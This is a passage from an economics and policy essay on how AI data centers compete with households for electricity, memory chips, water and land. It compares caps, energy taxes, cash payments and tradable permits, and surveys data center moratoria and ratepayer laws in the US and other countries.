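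The results are mostly consistent. A new data center tends to lower other customers' electricity rates where there is spare capacity or utilities can add it cheaply, and tends to raise them where supply is tight and an auction sets one price for everybody, as in PJM.

People still disagree about how much data centers are to blame for the rise in PJM's auction price. Beer and colleagues estimate that growing demand, mainly from data centers, explains about half of the jump from $28.92 to $269.92, and that retiring power stations and changes to the auction rules explain the rest. Boswall, Knuhtsen and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026), in *Full of Cold Air*, mainly blame PJM, and estimate that errors in its model have cost residents $12 billion. They work for SemiAnalysis, a research firm that sells data on the AI industry.

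There may be no single right way to divide the blame. Suppose the data center in the example had needed only 5 MW, and a 5 MW power station had closed in the same year. Either change alone would have left the price at $50, but together they would have pushed it to $300, so avoiding either one would have prevented the whole increase. The monitor's figure is a fair estimate of what customers would save without the data centers, but it doesn't rule out other causes.

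### Memory chips

AI data centers need enormous amounts of memory, which phones and laptops also need. A shortage of chips, Noah Smith's main example of an AI-specific constraint, can therefore affect those devices too. IDC's *Global Memory Shortage Crisis* (2025) explains that chipmakers produce memory for AI and for consumer devices from the same silicon wafers, so each wafer they use for AI leaves one fewer for phones and computers.

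AI buyers are winning the competition for memory chips. *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more* (Gangwar, 2026) summarizes the December forecast from IDC, a market research firm. Long-term supply agreements and AI orders now take up about half of the world's memory capacity. IDC expects phone shipments to fall 14 percent in 2026 and another 12.6 percent in 2027, to 953 million, the lowest number since 2012. It expects PC shipments to fall 13.9 percent and then 11.2 percent, to their lowest since 2005.

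IDC expects the average phone to cost $682 in 2027, up from about $455 in 2025. Part of that increase comes from cheap phones disappearing, which raises the average even if no other phone gets more expensive. But IDC also expects every major brand to raise its prices by 10 to 30 percent, and PC prices to rise by 15.7 percent in 2027. People would spend slightly more on phones in total in 2027 than in 2026 and get 137 million fewer.

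IDC's forecasts for smartphone shipments in 2026 have changed during the year. In February, Popal and Jeronimo's *Worldwide Smartphone Market to Decline 13% in 2026* (2026) predicted a fall of 12.9 percent. By August, Popal, Jeronimo and Reith's *Smartphone Shipments Set for Record 16.7% Drop in 2026* (2026) was predicting a larger fall than IDC does now. The shortage itself is not in doubt. Shipments in the third quarter of 2026 were a record 22 percent lower than a year earlier, according to IDC's *Global Smartphone Shipments Drop Record High of 22% in Q3 2026* (2026).

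People who buy the cheapest phones lose most. Companies sold 533 million phones for less than $200 in 2025. IDC expects them to sell about 180 million in 2027, while iPhone shipments fall by only 2.8 percent that year. Companies had been selling 171 million phones a year for under $100, and Popal and Jeronimo warned that these would stop being worth making and that the Middle East and Africa would suffer most. Baburajan (2026), in *Global Smartphone Market to Crash 12.6% in 2027*, also names India and China among the markets in trouble.

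Some people who can't buy a new phone will keep their old one longer or buy a used one. The memory shortage should also end, because manufacturers can build more factories. IDC expects relief in the second half of 2028, though AI companies will probably get the first of the new supply.

### Water and land

Data centers use water for cooling. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory estimated that American data centers consumed about 17 billion gallons directly in 2023, which is less than the country's public water systems supply in half a day. The power stations that supplied their electricity used about 211 billion gallons more, less than American farmers use for irrigation in two days.

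Data centers can use a much larger share of the water locally than they do nationally. In The Dalles, a small city in Oregon, Google's data centers used more than a quarter of the city's water in 2021. Water is expensive to move over long distances, so a small national share doesn't help a town whose own supply is running low.

Data centers take up even less of the country's land. A large site takes very roughly an acre per megawatt, which would put the American total well under 100,000 acres, or about 0.01 percent of the area of American farmland. Solar farms to supply all of their electricity might cover another 700,000 acres, which is still less than 0.1 percent of farmland.

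Data centers need land near power lines and fiber-optic cables. In Loudoun County, Virginia, which has the densest cluster of data centers in the world, developers have paid millions of dollars an acre for suitable sites. American farmland costs a little over $4,000 an acre on average. A builder who paid $3 million for an acre and fit ten townhouses on it would spend $300,000 on land for each one. Few builders could match that price, so data centers do displace housing on these sites.

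### What it costs a household

Data centers account for $6.3 billion of PJM's latest auction. If homes pay 40 percent of that, an average household of 2.5 people pays about $95 a year, or $8 a month. Without the price cap, it might be nearer $270 a year, even if data centers caused the whole difference. These figures leave out any effect on the price of the electricity itself, which also rose. PJM's total wholesale costs rose from $43.5 billion in 2024 to $67 billion in 2025. On the same assumptions, that increase comes to about $350 a year per household, but it includes changes unrelated to AI, such as in the price of natural gas.

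For a household with an income of $20,000 a year, $95 is about half a percent of income and $350 is a little under 2 percent. Some families will have to cut back on heating or food to pay that. This is a hardship, but much less severe than the earlier example, in which people could afford only half the energy they needed to live.

The memory shortage may be harder on very poor people, even though a phone is less essential than heat. If the cheapest phone goes from $100 to $150, someone living on $3 a day needs another 17 days' income to buy one. For many people in poor countries, a phone is their bank and their only connection to the internet. Being without one would make it harder to earn a living, though it would not by itself leave anyone without food or shelter.

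How much poor households buy is a better guide to when competition with AI turns into deprivation than prices alone, because wages may rise too and caps like PJM's hide some of the pressure. The first sign would probably be that more homes lose their electricity over unpaid bills, and low-income families use less of it, in regions with many data centers but not in similar regions without them. Capacity prices can give some warning, since PJM usually sets them before customers have to pay. Food should be among the last necessities AI makes scarce, because data centers still use very little of the land and water that farms depend on.

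## How a cap on AI's energy or computing power would work

A shortage of chips keeps AI from buying up all the energy, but only until firms build more chips. A cap, meaning a legal limit on how much energy or compute AI may use, could do the same for as long as a government enforces it. This would be an AI-specific constraint, because data centers, unlike households, would need permission to use the energy they buy.

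In the earlier example, ten people each earn $100 a day and each need 20 of the 1,000 kWh for sale, but data centers bid the price up to $10 per kWh, so each person can afford only 10 kWh. Any one of a cap, a tax on AI's energy or a cash payment could let each person buy 20 kWh again.

### Three ways to leave people 200 kWh

Suppose the government limits data centers to 800 kWh a day. That leaves 200 kWh for people, who have $1,000 a day between them, so sellers can charge them at most $5 per kWh. Sellers also compete for the data centers' limited business, so data centers pay $5 too.

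AI owners still earn $10 from each kWh, so the right to use one is worth $5 to them. If the government auctions permits for the 800 kWh, it collects $4,000 a day. If it gives the permits away, whoever receives them keeps the $4,000.

A tax of $5 on each kWh that AI uses has the same effect. AI owners will pay no more than $10 per kWh, including the tax, so sellers get no more than $5. People can again afford 200 kWh, data centers use the other 800, and the tax raises $4,000.

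The government could instead tax owners $1,000 a day and pay each person $100. Energy would still cost $10 per kWh, but each person would have $200 and could buy 20 kWh. Most of the money would have to come from the owners of energy, because AI owners who earn only slightly more per kWh than they pay have almost no profit to tax.

In all three cases data centers use 800 kWh and people use 200, so the economy produces the same things, but different people bear the cost. Energy sellers took in $10,000 a day before the government acted and take in only $5,000 under the cap or the energy tax, while the cash payment costs owners just $1,000 in total. AI owners would do best under a cap with free permits, which would give them $4,000 a day at the energy sellers' expense.

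A cap or an energy tax can also help people earn a living. As explained earlier, if an AI can do a person's daily work with 10 kWh, then without either policy the person's daily wage buys only 10 kWh, whatever the price of energy. With the cap, the AI's 10 kWh costs $50 plus $50 for permits, so the person can still earn $100 a day. People don't need permits for the energy they use themselves, so they pay $5 per kWh and the wage buys 20 kWh.

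### When AI becomes more valuable

Now suppose AI owners find a way to earn $20 from each kWh, while wages stay at $100.

| Policy | Price people pay, AI earning $10 | kWh per person | Price people pay, AI earning $20 | kWh per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $10 | 10 | $20 | 5 |
| 800 kWh cap | $5 | 20 | $5 | 20 |
| $5 energy tax | $5 | 20 | $15 | 6.7 |
| $100 payment | $10 | 20 | $20 | 10 |

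Only the cap still protects people without adjustment. The value of a permit rises from $5 to $15, but people still pay the same price for energy. To protect people equally well with the other policies, the government would have to triple the energy tax to $15 or the payment to $300.

The cap needs adjusting when the energy supply changes. If a drought cut the supply to 900 kWh, data centers could still take 800, and people would be back to 10 kWh each. If companies built enough power stations to supply 2,000 kWh, the cap would leave 1,200 kWh for people, who need only 200, and AI could not use the surplus. A better rule would reserve 200 kWh for people and let AI use the rest, much like the "human reservation" that Korinek and Stiglitz discuss.

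A cap on data centers also doesn't stop rich people from outbidding poor ones. An AI owner could buy some of the remaining 200 kWh to heat a swimming pool. In *Is the Price System or Rationing More Effective* (1974), the economist Martin Weitzman found that rationing works better than markets when people's needs are similar and their incomes are very unequal. People have similar needs for basic food and heat, and their incomes would be very unequal if a few people owned the AI, so a government might have to guarantee each person a share as well as limit data centers.

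### Weitzman's rule

If the government knew exactly what AI could earn from energy, it could match the effect of any cap with a tax. In *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974), Weitzman asked whether a tax or a cap works better when the government doesn't know this and can't change its decision right away.

To apply his rule here, let q be the energy left for people, B(q) its benefit to them, and C(q) its cost, which is the value of what AI could have produced with it. The government can set q directly, as a cap does. Or it can set the price AI owners pay for energy and let them decide how much to leave. The advantage of setting the price is approximately

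Δ = σ²B″/(2C″²) + σ²/(2C″)

where σ² measures how uncertain the government is about what AI can earn from another kWh. B″ is negative and shows how quickly an extra kWh becomes less valuable to people as they get more. C″ is positive and shows how quickly the cost of taking another kWh from AI rises.

The term σ²/(2C″) is the benefit of flexibility. With a fixed price, AI owners give up more energy the less useful it turns out to be to them. The term with B″ is the harm to people from not knowing how much energy they will get. If B″ is larger in magnitude than C″, Δ is negative and the government should set the quantity.

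Suppose each extra kWh is worth 50 cents less to people than the one before, and each kWh taken from AI costs 10 cents more than the one before. The government's estimate of what AI earns per kWh is typically off by $2, so σ² is 4. If AI earns $2 more per kWh than expected, AI owners facing a fixed price use 20 kWh more than the government planned. Δ is −80, so a cap is better by $80 a day on average. If the value to people falls by 2 cents with each extra kWh instead of 50, Δ is +16 and a price is better by $16 a day on average.

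Weitzman gives the example of an emergency rescue that needs a certain number of planes. The government could offer a price per flight and hope that enough pilots turn up, but it would do better to order the planes. Energy is similar when people have barely enough to live on, because losing a little is a disaster, while gaining a little matters much less.

Few households are in that position because of AI today. Someone who has to cut their electricity use by 1 percent can turn down the heating slightly, so B″ is small. The rule therefore probably favors a tax for now. The rule would favor a cap if people were close to not having enough.

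Two other considerations favor a cap over a tax. If AI becomes more valuable while people's wages fall, AI owners will want to use more energy just when losing it would hurt people most. Weitzman shows that this kind of correlation strengthens the case for setting quantities rather than prices. He also notes that the choice between the two wouldn't matter if the government could adjust its policy continually, but AI may improve faster than legislatures can change a tax.

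*Prices vs. Quantities* (Kang, 2026) finds that a simple limit on quantity is best for a regulator who judges each policy by its worst possible outcome, even if the regulator can charge different prices for different amounts. A uniform tax can be better if the regulator knows whether the people who most want to use something also do the most harm. Planning for the worst makes more sense when lives are at stake than when the harm is a slightly higher electricity bill.

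Governments can also combine a tax with a cap. Weitzman (2018) points out in *Prices or Quantities Dominate Banking and Borrowing* that a price with limits on quantity can do at least as well as either alone. In the example, a $5 tax with an 800 kWh limit would raise money in ordinary times and still protect people if AI suddenly became more valuable.

### Why not just give people money?

Being outbid is not in itself a market failure. When a household pays more for electricity, someone else receives the extra money. Economists call this a pecuniary externality, and Lee and Schmalz (2026), in *Data Centers and Electricity Bills*, note that this effect doesn't make the economy less efficient in an ideal market. If the only problem is that some people are too poor, the government could give them money and let AI use whatever its owners will pay for.

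Cash would also waste less than the cap. Under the cap, someone might buy a kWh for $5 to heat a spare room because the warmth is worth $6 to them, even though a data center could have used it to produce something worth $10. If they had cash and a kWh cost $10, they would leave the room cold and spend the $10 on something they wanted more.

But people can still starve in an efficient economy. In his emails with Newman, Noah Smith notes that the textbook case of one owner and a starving population is "even Pareto optimal", meaning nobody can gain unless someone else loses. Cash payments prevent this only if the government raises the money and pays it out in time.

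In Lee and Schmalz's model, a new data center can hurt households because it makes electricity more expensive right away, while they get the utility's revenue back only later. The higher price does no harm to households that can borrow enough in the meantime, but the others have to spend less on other things. That lowers the value of their homes, so they can borrow even less and have to cut their spending again. Moving away might help, but they can't afford to.

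Paying households back right away would prevent this, and the government wouldn't have to refund the whole bill. The smallest refund that works, as a share of the bill, is

1 − (what the household can cover by itself) / (its electricity bill)

A household that can pay $60 of a $100 electricity bill needs a $40 refund. If the bill doubles, it needs $140. A government that raised the refund only in proportion to electricity prices would therefore leave people short. Lee and Schmalz treat all households as identical and assume that they eventually get all of the utility's revenue back. Someone who owned no part of the utility and received no refund would be worse off than anyone in the model.

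Instead of repeatedly updating the payment, a government could give each person a right to 20 kWh a day, which they could use or sell. In the example, that would always be enough to live on, and the right would become more valuable as energy prices rose. People who needed less energy could sell some to a data center, which would avoid the waste of a cap. At $10 per kWh, the rights would cost owners $2,000 a day, twice as much as the cash payment, because people would no longer spend their wages on energy. To prevent people from permanently selling their rights, the law could let them sell only that day's energy.

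Another option is to produce more energy. *Five Concerns About AI Data Centers, and What to Do About Them* (2026), by the technology policy think tank ITIF, recommends making it easier for every kind of project to connect to the grid "rather than restricting one category of demand". This is good advice while chip shortages limit how much electricity data centers can use, because new power stations can then lower prices for everyone. In the example, though, AI owners will pay $10 per kWh for as much electricity as they can get, so doubling the supply would leave the price at $10, and each person could still afford only 10 kWh.

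### Capping energy or capping compute

Limits on compute and limits on data centers' energy and land both restrict data centers, but they have different effects as technology improves, and energy is much easier to measure than compute. In *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, Smith lists both as examples of AI-specific constraints, but says they "boil down to the same thing".

Electricity meters already record how much power a data center uses. But *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) notes that power use alone can't show whether a data center is training an AI or simulating the climate. The government could avoid this problem by limiting all data centers, but then those that store hospital records or stream video would have to compete with AI for permits. Companies could also build their own power stations, so the cap would have to cover electricity that never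 reaches the public grid.

A compute cap could limit either the total number of calculations a company's chips perform or the speed at which they can perform them (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026, *How to Catch a GPU*). Speed is easier to check, because a regulator can count chips and look up their ratings. But these ratings are theoretical maximums. *The case for more fine grained tracking of compute for AI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, warns that they are also becoming harder to compare as chip designs diverge.

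A regulator could start by counting calculations from cloud companies' billing records, but these don't cover companies that run their own chips. Meters built into the chips could cover those companies too. In one design, each chip has an allowance that counts down as the chip works, and the chip shuts off when the allowance reaches zero. Ansari reports that no working prototype exists. Chipmakers might need 18 months to 4 years to develop such meters, and it would take another 4 years for enough of the new chips to come into use.

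The law would also have to define AI compute. The economist Brian Albrecht asks in Economic Forces' *A compute tax is a REALLY dumb idea* (2026) whether the definition would include a chip rendering a video game or a phone correcting spelling. He argues that companies would relabel their work to escape a narrow definition, and that a broad one would cover everything with a processor. He is writing about a tax, but a cap has the same problem.

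Most existing proposals for compute limits aim to prevent catastrophes, so they restrict the training of the most powerful models. A cap to protect people's resources would have to limit the total compute or energy that all AI uses, including the everyday running of models. Hidden data centers would weaken this kind of cap much less than a cap meant to prevent catastrophes. Koopmanschap and Barten report that satellites reliably find sites that use more than 10 MW but may miss smaller ones. A single hidden site might be enough to build a dangerous model, but 10 MW is only about 0.03 percent of the power that American data centers use.

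An energy cap would limit AI less as chips improved, because AI could do more calculations with the same electricity. Epoch AI's *AI energy use* puts the improvement in chips' energy efficiency at roughly 40 percent a year. If that continued for five years, 800 kWh would run more than five times as many calculations. Under a compute cap, AI would do the same number of calculations with about 150 kWh, leaving about 650 kWh more for people.

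Better software lets AI do more under either kind of cap. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) reviews an estimate that the compute needed to train a language model to a given level of performance halved every 8.4 months between 2012 and 2023. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that the compute needed falls by a factor of 2 to 6 each year, and Peter Barnett of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute cites estimates of 3 to 60 in *The Closing Window* (2026). These figures mainly cover training, but *Efficiency vs Capability* finds that the compute needed to run models has fallen at a similar rate.

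At the 8.4-month rate, AI could do about 140 times as much work after five years under a fixed compute cap, and about 760 times as much under a fixed energy cap. Progress might be slower under a compute cap. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) finds that many software improvements help most when developers use a lot of compute, so limiting compute could make them less useful and harder to discover.

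This growth is a problem for any plan to protect jobs with a cap. If AI can do hundreds of times as much work with the same energy or compute, it may take over many of the tasks that the cap was supposed to leave for people. To prevent this, a government would have to keep tightening the cap.

An energy cap would still keep AI from taking people's energy, however good the software became. An energy tax would do this less well, because it would have to rise with the value AI gets from each kWh. That value would double about every six months if chips and software improved at these rates and the price of AI's work stayed the same, but the price would probably fall as AI did more of it.

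The cap doesn't guarantee that people can pay for the energy it leaves them. If wages in the example fell to $20 a day, the ten people could pay only $1 per kWh for the 200 kWh they need. If each kWh cost $2 to produce, nobody would sell it to them for $1, so they would need cash as well as the cap.

### Tradable permits

A government that caps AI's energy use has to decide which companies may use the energy. It could give each company a fixed limit, but some would get more value from a kilowatt-hour than others. If it instead issues permits that companies can trade, those that can earn the most from energy will buy permits from the rest, and the total energy allowed will stay the same.

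In *AI Cap-and-Trade*, Bornstein and Bedi (2026) propose a system of this kind, modeled on markets for pollution permits. They want to cut emissions and help smaller companies compete, rather than protect households' energy. The permits, called AI Allowances, would cover running models for customers but not training them, because Bornstein and Bedi worry that limiting training would hurt research. Large AI companies would receive free allowances each year, which they could use, sell or save. A company that exceeded its allowances would pay a heavy penalty.

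The number of allowances a company receives is

A = O × B × C

where O is the amount of computing it does, B is a benchmark for the energy each unit of computing should take, and C is an adjustment that regulators could use to reward clean energy or punish past violations.

Suppose the benchmark is 1 kWh per unit of computing, C is 1, and two companies each do 100 units. Each receives allowances for 100 kWh. One company needs only 80 kWh, so it can sell allowances for 20 kWh to the other, which needs 120. Both companies have a reason to become more efficient, since using less energy leaves them with more allowances to sell or fewer to buy.

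But the formula does not set a fixed limit on AI's energy use. If both companies double their computing, they receive twice as many allowances and can use 400 kWh between them instead of 200. Regulators could lower the benchmark each year, but total energy use would still rise if computing grew faster than the benchmark fell.

Bornstein and Bedi prove that companies would do less computing under their system than without it. In their model, each calculation has a running cost a, and the system adds the price of an allowance, b. The best number of calculations for a company falls from (k/a)^(1/(k+1)) to (k/(a+b))^(1/(k+1)), where k describes how quickly more computing improves the results. If k and a are both 1 and b is 3, the company does half as much computing.

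The proof assumes that a company's allowances are fixed, but under the formula a company gets more when it does more computing. A company that exactly meets the benchmark would get enough new allowances to cover any extra computing, perhaps after a delay, so it would have little reason to do less. To protect people's energy supply, the government would have to fix the total number of allowances. It could then auction them and use the money to help people pay for what they need.

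Saving permits for later could also weaken the protection. In the example, data centers that used only 700 kWh a day for a month could save 3,000 kWh of permits, then use 900 kWh a day for the next month. People would have plenty of energy at first and then only half of what they need. To prevent this, the government could let companies trade permits but make unused ones expire.

Bornstein and Bedi would give allowances away because they fear that companies would otherwise move abroad, which they call "AI leakage". Whether leakage matters depends on what the cap is for. If data centers leave a country, its households no longer compete with them for electricity, but its workers still compete with AI because companies can buy AI services over the internet from a country without a cap.

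## The limits on data centers that governments have adopted or proposed

Governments have restricted data centers for reasons such as electricity bills, overloaded grids and local water supplies. None appears to have limited AI's energy use to stop AI owners from outbidding people for necessities. The strictest measures are moratoria, or temporary bans on new projects. Milder laws allow data centers but cut off their power first in a shortage, and the mildest only change what data centers pay.

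### Moratoria

The broadest proposed ban is the Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced in March 2026. It would halt construction of AI data centers across the United States until Congress passes laws that make AI products safe, keep data centers from raising electricity bills or harming the environment, and ensure that workers share in AI's economic gains. The condition about workers is unusual because most limits on data centers don't address incomes. The bill leaves Congress to decide how to share those gains.

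A national moratorium would cap data centers' energy use at roughly its current level, about 6 percent of American electricity. In the previous section's example, people had enough to live on even when data centers used 80 percent of all energy. A moratorium today would therefore restrict AI far more than is needed to protect people's energy supply, although Sanders also wants it for other reasons.

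A federal moratorium on data centers has little support in Congress. Frank Pallone, the top Democrat on the House energy committee, endorsed one in June 2026. But few of his colleagues agreed, and the House Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries, avoided endorsing it, according to *Data center moratorium still has few takers on Capitol Hill* (Siegel and Portuondo, 2026). Neither chamber has passed the bill.

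New York became the first state to impose a statewide pause when Governor Kathy Hochul issued Executive Order No. 62 on July 14, 2026. She issued it instead of signing a one-year moratorium that the legislature had passed on June 4, by 44 votes to 16 in the Senate and 102 to 39 in the Assembly, according to Best Law Firms' *New York State Legislature Passes First-in-the-Nation Data Center Moratorium*. The bill would also make large data centers buy at least a third of their electricity from renewable sources by 2030. The Rockland County Business Journal expected Hochul to veto it, and in late July, Burns (2026), in *Behind the New York data center pause is legislation*, described it as set aside for now.

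The order stops the state from issuing discretionary environmental permits for data centers that can use 50 MW or more. Hochul said that data centers threatened to raise utility bills and "deplete our natural resources". She expects the pause to last about a year, but *New York Just Pressed Pause on Large Data Center Permitting* (2026), by the law firm Foley, notes that the order sets no deadline. The pause ends when a state agency finishes studying how data centers affect the grid, water, air and nearby communities.

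New York's order pausing new hyperscale data centers halted $10 billion of development, according to Bisnow's *N.Y. Governor Signs First Statewide Data Center Moratorium, Halting $10B Of Development* (2026). But existing data centers can use as much power as before, and the order doesn't apply to projects whose permit applications were already complete. It also exempts sites used mainly for manufacturing, medical care, education or research, according to MeriTalk SLG's *New York Pauses New Hyperscale Data Centers for Up to One Year*. A developer could also still build a 49 MW site, which would use as much electricity as about 40,000 homes.

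In April 2026, Maine's legislature passed a moratorium on data centers of 20 MW or more, but Governor Janet Mills vetoed it. Lawmakers in Georgia, Oklahoma, Vermont and several other states introduced similar bills. Some local governments have adopted their own limits. St. Charles, Missouri, was among the first, and in August 2025 it banned new data centers for a year.

Other countries paused construction earlier, and most have since replaced the pause with permanent rules.

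| Place | Pause | What replaced it |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore | No new data centers from 2019 to early 2022 | The government awards limited amounts of capacity to the applicants it prefers |
| Amsterdam and neighboring Haarlemmermeer | No new data centers from July 2019 to mid-2020 | Data centers may be built only in certain zones, up to a limit on their total power |
| Netherlands | No new sites above 10 hectares and 70 MW, from February 2022 | A lasting ban on such sites outside two areas in the north |
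| Dublin | No new grid connections from about 2022, originally expected to last until 2028 | Since December 2025, new data centers in Ireland must provide enough generation or storage to match their demand |

Singapore has little land and few ways to produce clean power, and data centers were using about 7 percent of its electricity. The government now allocates a fixed amount of data center capacity, much like the permits in the previous section. But it judges applications instead of auctioning the capacity, so the winning companies probably keep most of the value of the right to build. In the first round, in 2023, it awarded about 80 MW to four applicants.

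The Dutch government argued that the largest data centers took too much of the country's renewable energy relative to what they contributed to society. It came closer than any of these other governments to saying that a scarce resource should go to other people even if data centers can pay more for it.

Ireland restricted new data centers without formally banning them. In 2021 its energy regulator told grid operators to consider whether a proposed site was in a congested area and could generate its own power, and the national grid operator then stopped accepting new data centers around Dublin. Blocking new connections limits energy use less effectively than a cap would. Data centers' share of Ireland's metered electricity still rose from 14 percent in 2021 to 23 percent in 2025, because companies that already had connections kept using more of the power they had contracted for.

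### Who loses power first

Texas has the best-known law that puts households ahead of data centers when electricity is short. Governor Greg Abbott signed Senate Bill 6 in June 2025, and it remains in force. It applies to customers that use 75 MW or more. Those that connect after 2025 must install equipment that lets the utility cut them off when the grid operator would otherwise have to black out homes. The grid operator can also tell them to switch to their own backup generators when an emergency is near. Hospitals and other critical facilities are exempt.

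Lawmakers wanted to prevent blackouts as demand from data centers grew. In February 2021, a winter storm had left more than 4 million Texas homes and businesses without power, and the state counted 246 deaths.

A rule like this fixes one weakness of a cap. In the previous section's drought example, data centers could still take their full 800 kWh a day when the supply fell to 900, leaving people only 100. If data centers had to give up power first, they would take 700 and people would keep the 200 they need.

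But Senate Bill 6 protects people only when the grid runs short of electricity. The 2021 blackout was only the fourth that the Texas grid operator had ever ordered. The law does not help families who can't afford the electricity that is available. To help them, a state could also require data centers to cut back whenever household electricity prices rose above a certain level.

PJM tried to go further by seeking the power to cut off large users that had not arranged for enough new power stations to match their demand. In October 2026 the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) rejected most of the plan. Howland (2026) reports in *FERC rejects most of PJM’s large load interconnection plan* that FERC thought the plan intruded on the states' authority and appeared to be discriminatory. Four months earlier, FERC had told grid operators to fix their rules on data centers (Sorg and Paullin,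 2026, *Federal Regulators Tell Electric Grid Operators to Fix Their Rules*).

Requiring data centers to bring new power stations would address the price increases for PJM's customers. In the earlier example, existing customers needed 95 MW. If the data center had brought 10 MW of its own, the price of capacity would have stayed at $50 per MW a day instead of rising to $300.

The *Power for the People Fact Sheet* from Rep. Paul Tonko's office describes a bill in Congress that would make data centers queue for grid connections and move those with their own generation and batteries to the front. The U.S. Senate's *GRID Act* (2026), from Republican Josh Hawley and Democrat Richard Blumenthal, would require new data centers to get their power from sources separate from the public grid. It would also guarantee that data centers don't raise consumers' rates, according to Axios' *Senate data-center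 costs bill ignites debate over consequences* (2026). Neither bill has become law.

### Making data centers pay

The House passed the Ratepayer Protection Act 417 to 3 on September 16, 2026, according to CBS News' *House passes bill to shield Americans from data center energy costs*. The bill would have required state regulators to consider whether customers using 100 MW or more should pay for the power stations and wires built to serve them, but regulators could then have decided against it.

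The bill failed in the Senate. Senator Jon Husted of Ohio sought quick passage the next day, but opponents blocked it (Roll Call, *Ratepayer bill aimed at data center buildout blocked in Senate*, 2026). On September 30 it got 57 votes, three short of the 60 it needed to advance. Only four Democrats voted for it (Boudreaux, *U.S. Senate tanks bill meant to shield Americans*, 2026). The other Democrats said it didn't go far enough (CBS News, *Senate Democrats block House-passed data center bill aimed at addressing energy costs*).

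Congress then passed a stronger rule as part of a much larger law, the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act (BAAJA). The Senate passed it by 62 to 33 on November 19, and the House by 249 to 176 on December 1. President Trump signed it on December 3 (White House, *Congressional Bill H.R. 2347 Signed into Law*, 2026). The law directs federal regulators to make large data centers pay for their electricity and for the grid upgrades they need (Edwards, *What BAAJA bill means for data centers*, 2026).

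Under the law, utilities will charge data centers more to use high-voltage transmission lines and will use the extra money to lower other customers' transmission charges. Goggin, Zimmerman and colleagues (2026), in *Grid Funding from Data Centers in BAAJA*, estimate that data centers will pay $55 billion, $35 billion more than they otherwise would. Senator Martin Heinrich of New Mexico, who helped write the law, says the period is ten years. If homes received 40 percent of the extra money, the average American household would save about $11 a year. By comparison, data centers' effect on PJM's latest capacity auction costs an average household there about $95 a year.

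None of this has started yet. FERC has to carry out much of the law, and McCarthy (2026) writes in *What does BAAJA mean for FERC?* that the main question is which of its many new tasks FERC should do first. States can also adopt protections that the law makes optional.

BAAJA's main purpose is to speed up permits for power lines, pipelines, power stations and other large projects. Blum (2026), in *Congress approves milestone legislation to super charge data center growth, renewable energy*, calls it "very much a data center bill", because a lack of power is the biggest obstacle to building data centers. Edwards quotes an environmental campaigner who called it a "massive giveaway" to the industry. More power stations should lower everyone's electricity prices while chips are scarce, but if AI becomes valuable enough to use all the new supply, the law will have helped AI grow without reserving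 any power for people.

Some states already have their own rules. In 2025 Ohio's regulator allowed the utility AEP Ohio to charge new data centers for at least 85 percent of the power they say they will need, for up to 12 years, even if they use less. Requests for connections then fell from about 30,000 MW to 13,000 MW. Many of the requests had probably been speculative, so this kind of rule could also reduce the inflated forecasts that have made PJM's customers pay for data centers that nobody has built. Oregon and Virginia have also created separate rates for very large users.

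None of these rules covers the higher prices that other customers pay when a data center uses up scarce capacity. Hawley and Blumenthal want to guarantee that nobody else pays more. Under that guarantee, the data center in the 95 MW example would have to pay $26,750 a day instead of $3,000, or supply its own power station.

### Could these rules protect incomes?

Someone who loses their job to AI gains very little from a lower transmission charge. BAAJA would help more if states divided the money equally among residents instead of reducing electricity rates, because rate cuts benefit people with large houses most. But the extra $3.5 billion a year comes to about $10 per American. Paying everyone $100 a month would cost more than 100 times as much.

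Under a less noticed part of BAAJA, utilities will have to report separately how much electricity they sell to data centers. This could turn out to be more useful than the better-known parts, because a government would need the information to enforce an energy cap or collect an energy tax.

The rules in Singapore and Amsterdam would be easier to turn into a real cap, since they already limit the total capacity of new data centers. Each government would have to extend the limit to existing sites and set it according to how much energy people need. Texas could expand its rule, which applies in emergencies, to cover times when electricity prices are high. None of these changes would replace the wages people lose to AI.

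### Building elsewhere

Heinrich opposes a moratorium on data centers because "it will simply push them to the places with the lowest standards", according to E&E News' *Heinrich releases data center energy plan*. He expects companies to build in the communities least able to resist.

Singapore's pause on new data centers is the best evidence that such limits lead companies to build elsewhere. Johor, the Malaysian state across a narrow strait, had about 10 MW of data center capacity in 2021 and more than 1,300 MW by 2024, counting sites still planned or under construction. Many of these sites serve customers in Singapore. Companies needed to build close to Singapore, which was turning new data centers away. The pause was not the only cause, because Johor also had cheaper land and power and the AI boom raised demand everywhere.

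Johor soon became more selective too. In its first months, a committee the state set up in 2024 rejected nearly 30 percent of applications, partly to protect water and power supplies. Companies can therefore run out of nearby places that will accept them, but this takes time, and the first places to accept them bear the burden.

It is too early to know whether New York's order will push construction to other states. If developers build in Pennsylvania or New Jersey instead, they will add to demand on PJM's grid, where capacity is already short. New Yorkers would have more power, but families in those states would pay more for theirs. A federal limit would prevent this shift between states, though companies could still build abroad.

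Governments can also benefit from relocation. Since 2022, China has encouraged companies to build data centers in its western provinces, where land and renewable energy are more plentiful than in its eastern cities. Moving a data center to a place with spare power reduces competition with households for electricity, but it doesn't reduce AI's competition with workers.

### Private power stations

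A company that can't get enough power from the grid can generate its own. In early 2026 the research firm Cleanview counted 46 planned American data center projects that would generate their own power, with a combined capacity of about 56 gigawatts, though many may never be built. Elon Musk's company xAI powers its data centers around Memphis, Tennessee, partly with gas turbines, some of them across the state line in Mississippi. During Dublin's pause, some Irish developers arranged to burn gas on site instead of waiting for a grid connection.

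A limit on grid electricity would not cover any of this. Yet Ireland now requires new data centers to provide their own generation or storage, and the GRID Act would take new American data centers off the grid entirely. Both approaches protect other people's electricity supply as long as fuel and equipment are plentiful.

Rules that require data centers to supply their own power work less well when fuel and generating equipment are scarce. A gas plant beside a data center burns fuel that could heat homes or run a public power station. Gas turbines are already in short supply, with manufacturers taking orders for delivery around 2030, so utilities have to compete with data center developers for them. In the earlier example, people would be no better off if data centers generated their own 900 kWh using the fuel needed to generate everyone's 1,000 kWh.

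### Losing to China

*Winning the Race*, the Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025, calls for building data centers and power stations faster. Its supporters fear that if the United States limits construction, China will gain the economic and military advantages of better AI, and the limit will leave Americans poorer or less safe without stopping the technology.

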